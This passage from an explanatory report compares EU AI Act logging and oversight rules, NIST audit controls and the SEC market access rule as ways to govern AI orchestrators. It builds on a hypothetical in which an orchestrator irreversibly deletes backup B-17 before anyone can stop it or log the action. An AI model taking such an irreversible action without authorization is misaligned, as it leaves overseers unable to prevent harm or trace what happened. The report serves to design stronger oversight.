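The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The log must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.

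The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result. The article has no such list for other high-risk systems, so it doesn't expressly require an orchestrator to record the exact command, who approved it or the policy version.

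*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that a log of tool calls, model versions and errors is not enough for compliance when people and AI work together, because many serious failures arise from unclear roles, delegation or poor oversight. For B-17, such a log might show the deletion and the administrator's click on "approve", but not that her screen omitted the state of the second copy. This is a good account of what an investigator needs, but it goes well beyond the wording of Article 12.

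Article 19 requires providers, who develop or sell the system, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* places the same duty on deployers, the organizations that use the system. If the orchestrator runs as a cloud service, the provider may control the whole log, leaving the deployer with nothing to keep. Six months may also be too short for logs of backup operations, since the administrator may not discover that B-17 is missing until she needs it a year later.

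### What a person must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand the system's limits and monitor its operation;
- remain aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
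- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

Under Article 26, deployers must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also suspend use of the system if they have reason to think using it as instructed may present a risk.

The Act therefore requires an override, but generally not an approval gate. An orchestrator that runs every command unless someone stops it could comply.

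For remote biometric identification, the Act bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The log must identify those people. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a recorded authorization, but it doesn't specify that the log entry must exist before the deployer acts. EU or national law can waive the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

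Police who use AI to search recorded footage for a particular suspect must usually ask a court or similar authority for permission, but they may ask up to 48 hours afterward. If the request is refused, they must stop the search immediately and delete the personal data linked to it. Such a rule would be useless for B-17, because a refusal two days after the deletion could not restore the backup.

### What the AI Act leaves open

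| Question | What the Act requires | What could still happen to B-17 |
|---|---|---|
| Must the record come before the action? | Automatic recording of relevant events | The service deletes B-17, and a crash prevents the log entry |
| Must the log reveal tampering? | Traceability appropriate to the system's purpose | An engineer changes "refused" to "approved" unnoticed |
| How fast must a stop work? | A stop button or similar procedure that leads to a safe state | The stop takes effect after the last file is gone |

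A regulator could derive stricter duties from the Act's general terms. Article 14 requires effective oversight that aims to prevent or minimize harm and is proportionate to the system's autonomy. A stop button does not make oversight effective if B-17 is gone before the administrator can react, so the provider would arguably have to add an approval gate or a holding period. Similarly, a log provides little traceability if its owner can secretly rewrite it.

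The argument about stopping seems stronger, because Article 14 states what oversight must achieve, while Article 12 requires only an "appropriate" level of traceability. But providers can still disagree about what "as appropriate and proportionate" means, at least until a court, regulator or technical standard settles this.

Technical papers sometimes present these stricter duties as settled law. Fatouros and colleagues describe an append-only log as a defense required by Article 14, which does not mention logs. Sharif says Article 12 imposes a duty to follow recognized logging standards, but that duty is not in the text. His draft also gives August 2026 as the date of application, although he revised it three weeks after the Omnibus took effect.

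### Standards and drafts

Technical standards could fill these gaps by specifying when to write a log entry or how to protect it. If a provider follows a European harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Sharif lists a relevant European document, prEN 18229-1, but the "pr" means it is a draft.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have been preparing ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging, which reached the draft international standard stage in 2025. Sharif's draft mistakenly describes it as a standard for AI life cycles. Like other ISO standards, it would be voluntary after publication unless a law or contract required it, and it would give no presumption of conformity with the AI Act unless Europe adopted it as a harmonised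 standard.

Sharif's Agent Audit Trail, the log format described earlier, specifies the order of events much more clearly. For Annex III systems, it requires a record of the authorization decision before any action that changes something outside the system. A second record then contains the outcome. The orchestrator would have to record permission to delete B-17 before sending the command.

However, this is an individual Internet-Draft that nobody is required to follow. Its front page lists "Standards Track" as the intended status, but that is Sharif's aim, not a decision by the Internet Engineering Task Force. The draft expires on 19 February 2027 unless a new version replaces it, and under its standard notice it should be cited only as "work in progress". A company could sensibly adopt its rule on the order of recording, but following the draft would not prove compliance with the AI Act.

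### NIST's security controls

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalog, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53). US federal agencies must apply controls from it, but its use is voluntary for most other organizations. NIST also defines baselines, or starting sets of controls, for systems where a failure would have a low, moderate or high impact.

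Three of its audit controls are especially relevant:

| Control | Basic requirement | Stronger options |
|---|---|---|
| AU-5, response to logging failures | Alert chosen people within a chosen time and take chosen further steps | Shut down or limit the system unless another log is available |
| AU-9, protection of audit information | Protect logs from unauthorized access, change and deletion, and raise an alert if any occurs | Write-once media, storage on a separate system, cryptographic protection |
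| AU-10, non-repudiation | Provide irrefutable evidence of who performed chosen actions | Verify the identity of people who reviewed the information |

AU-5 lets an organization decide what happens after the alert. NIST's examples include shutting the system down and overwriting the oldest records, so a system that fails open can comply. Shutting down is a form of failing closed, but no baseline includes that option, even for high-impact systems. The shutdown also happens only after the system detects a failure. Before then, an orchestrator could delete B-17 without a record, which the audit-first rule would prevent.

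AU-9 is more specific than the AI Act about protecting the log. The high-impact baseline includes storing the log on a separate system and protecting it cryptographically, which would make it harder for the engineer in the earlier example to rewrite the refusal unnoticed.

AU-10 applies by default only to high-impact systems. It covers actions that a process, such as an orchestrator, takes on a person's behalf. The organization has to choose which actions require evidence of who performed them. If it chooses backup deletions, the record should connect the deletion of B-17 to the administrator whose authority the orchestrator used.

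The catalog has an option for a case like B-17. CP-9(7), an enhancement to its backup control, requires two authorized people to approve the deletion of backup information that the organization has designated. This is a true approval gate, but it too is absent from every baseline, so an agency has to choose to add it.

NIST has also begun work specifically on agents. In January 2026, it asked for public comments on agent security, and in February it published a concept paper on agent identity and authorization, which also covers auditing and non-repudiation. Neither document imposes a requirement.

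### Checks before securities orders

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in 2010. It requires brokers with access to an exchange to have controls that check orders before they reach the market. The controls must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an unreasonable price or size, or appear to be duplicates.

The broker must keep direct and exclusive control over these checks, with a narrow exception for some that another broker can perform better. It must review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

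The equivalent for an orchestrator would be the storage gateway described earlier, controlled by the company responsible for the backups. The rule's aggregate limits are also worth copying. The gateway could, for example, allow at most five deletions per hour.

Under the market access rule, people set limits in advance and software applies them. The rule does not require a person to approve each order, so it is a precedent for automatic checks but not for operator authorization. It also does not require a durable record of each order before dispatch, and other rules govern trading records.

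Orders are also easier to check than most commands. Software can compare a price or quantity with a numerical limit, but the danger of deleting B-17 depends on whether another good copy exists. A broker can also cap its possible financial loss, but such a cap doesn't help if B-17 held the only copy of a customer's records. Exchanges accept orders only through known connections, while an orchestrator may be able to bypass its gateway.

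Such a rule was in force on 1 August 2012, when faulty software at Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost over $460 million after about 45 minutes of trading. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails pointing to the error before the market opened, but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. In 2013 the SEC found that Knight's controls had been inadequate and imposed a $12 million penalty, in its first case under the rule.

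The rule already required regular reviews, so a similar rule for orchestrators should probably also require a practical test, such as the dummy deletion request suggested earlier for human reviewers.
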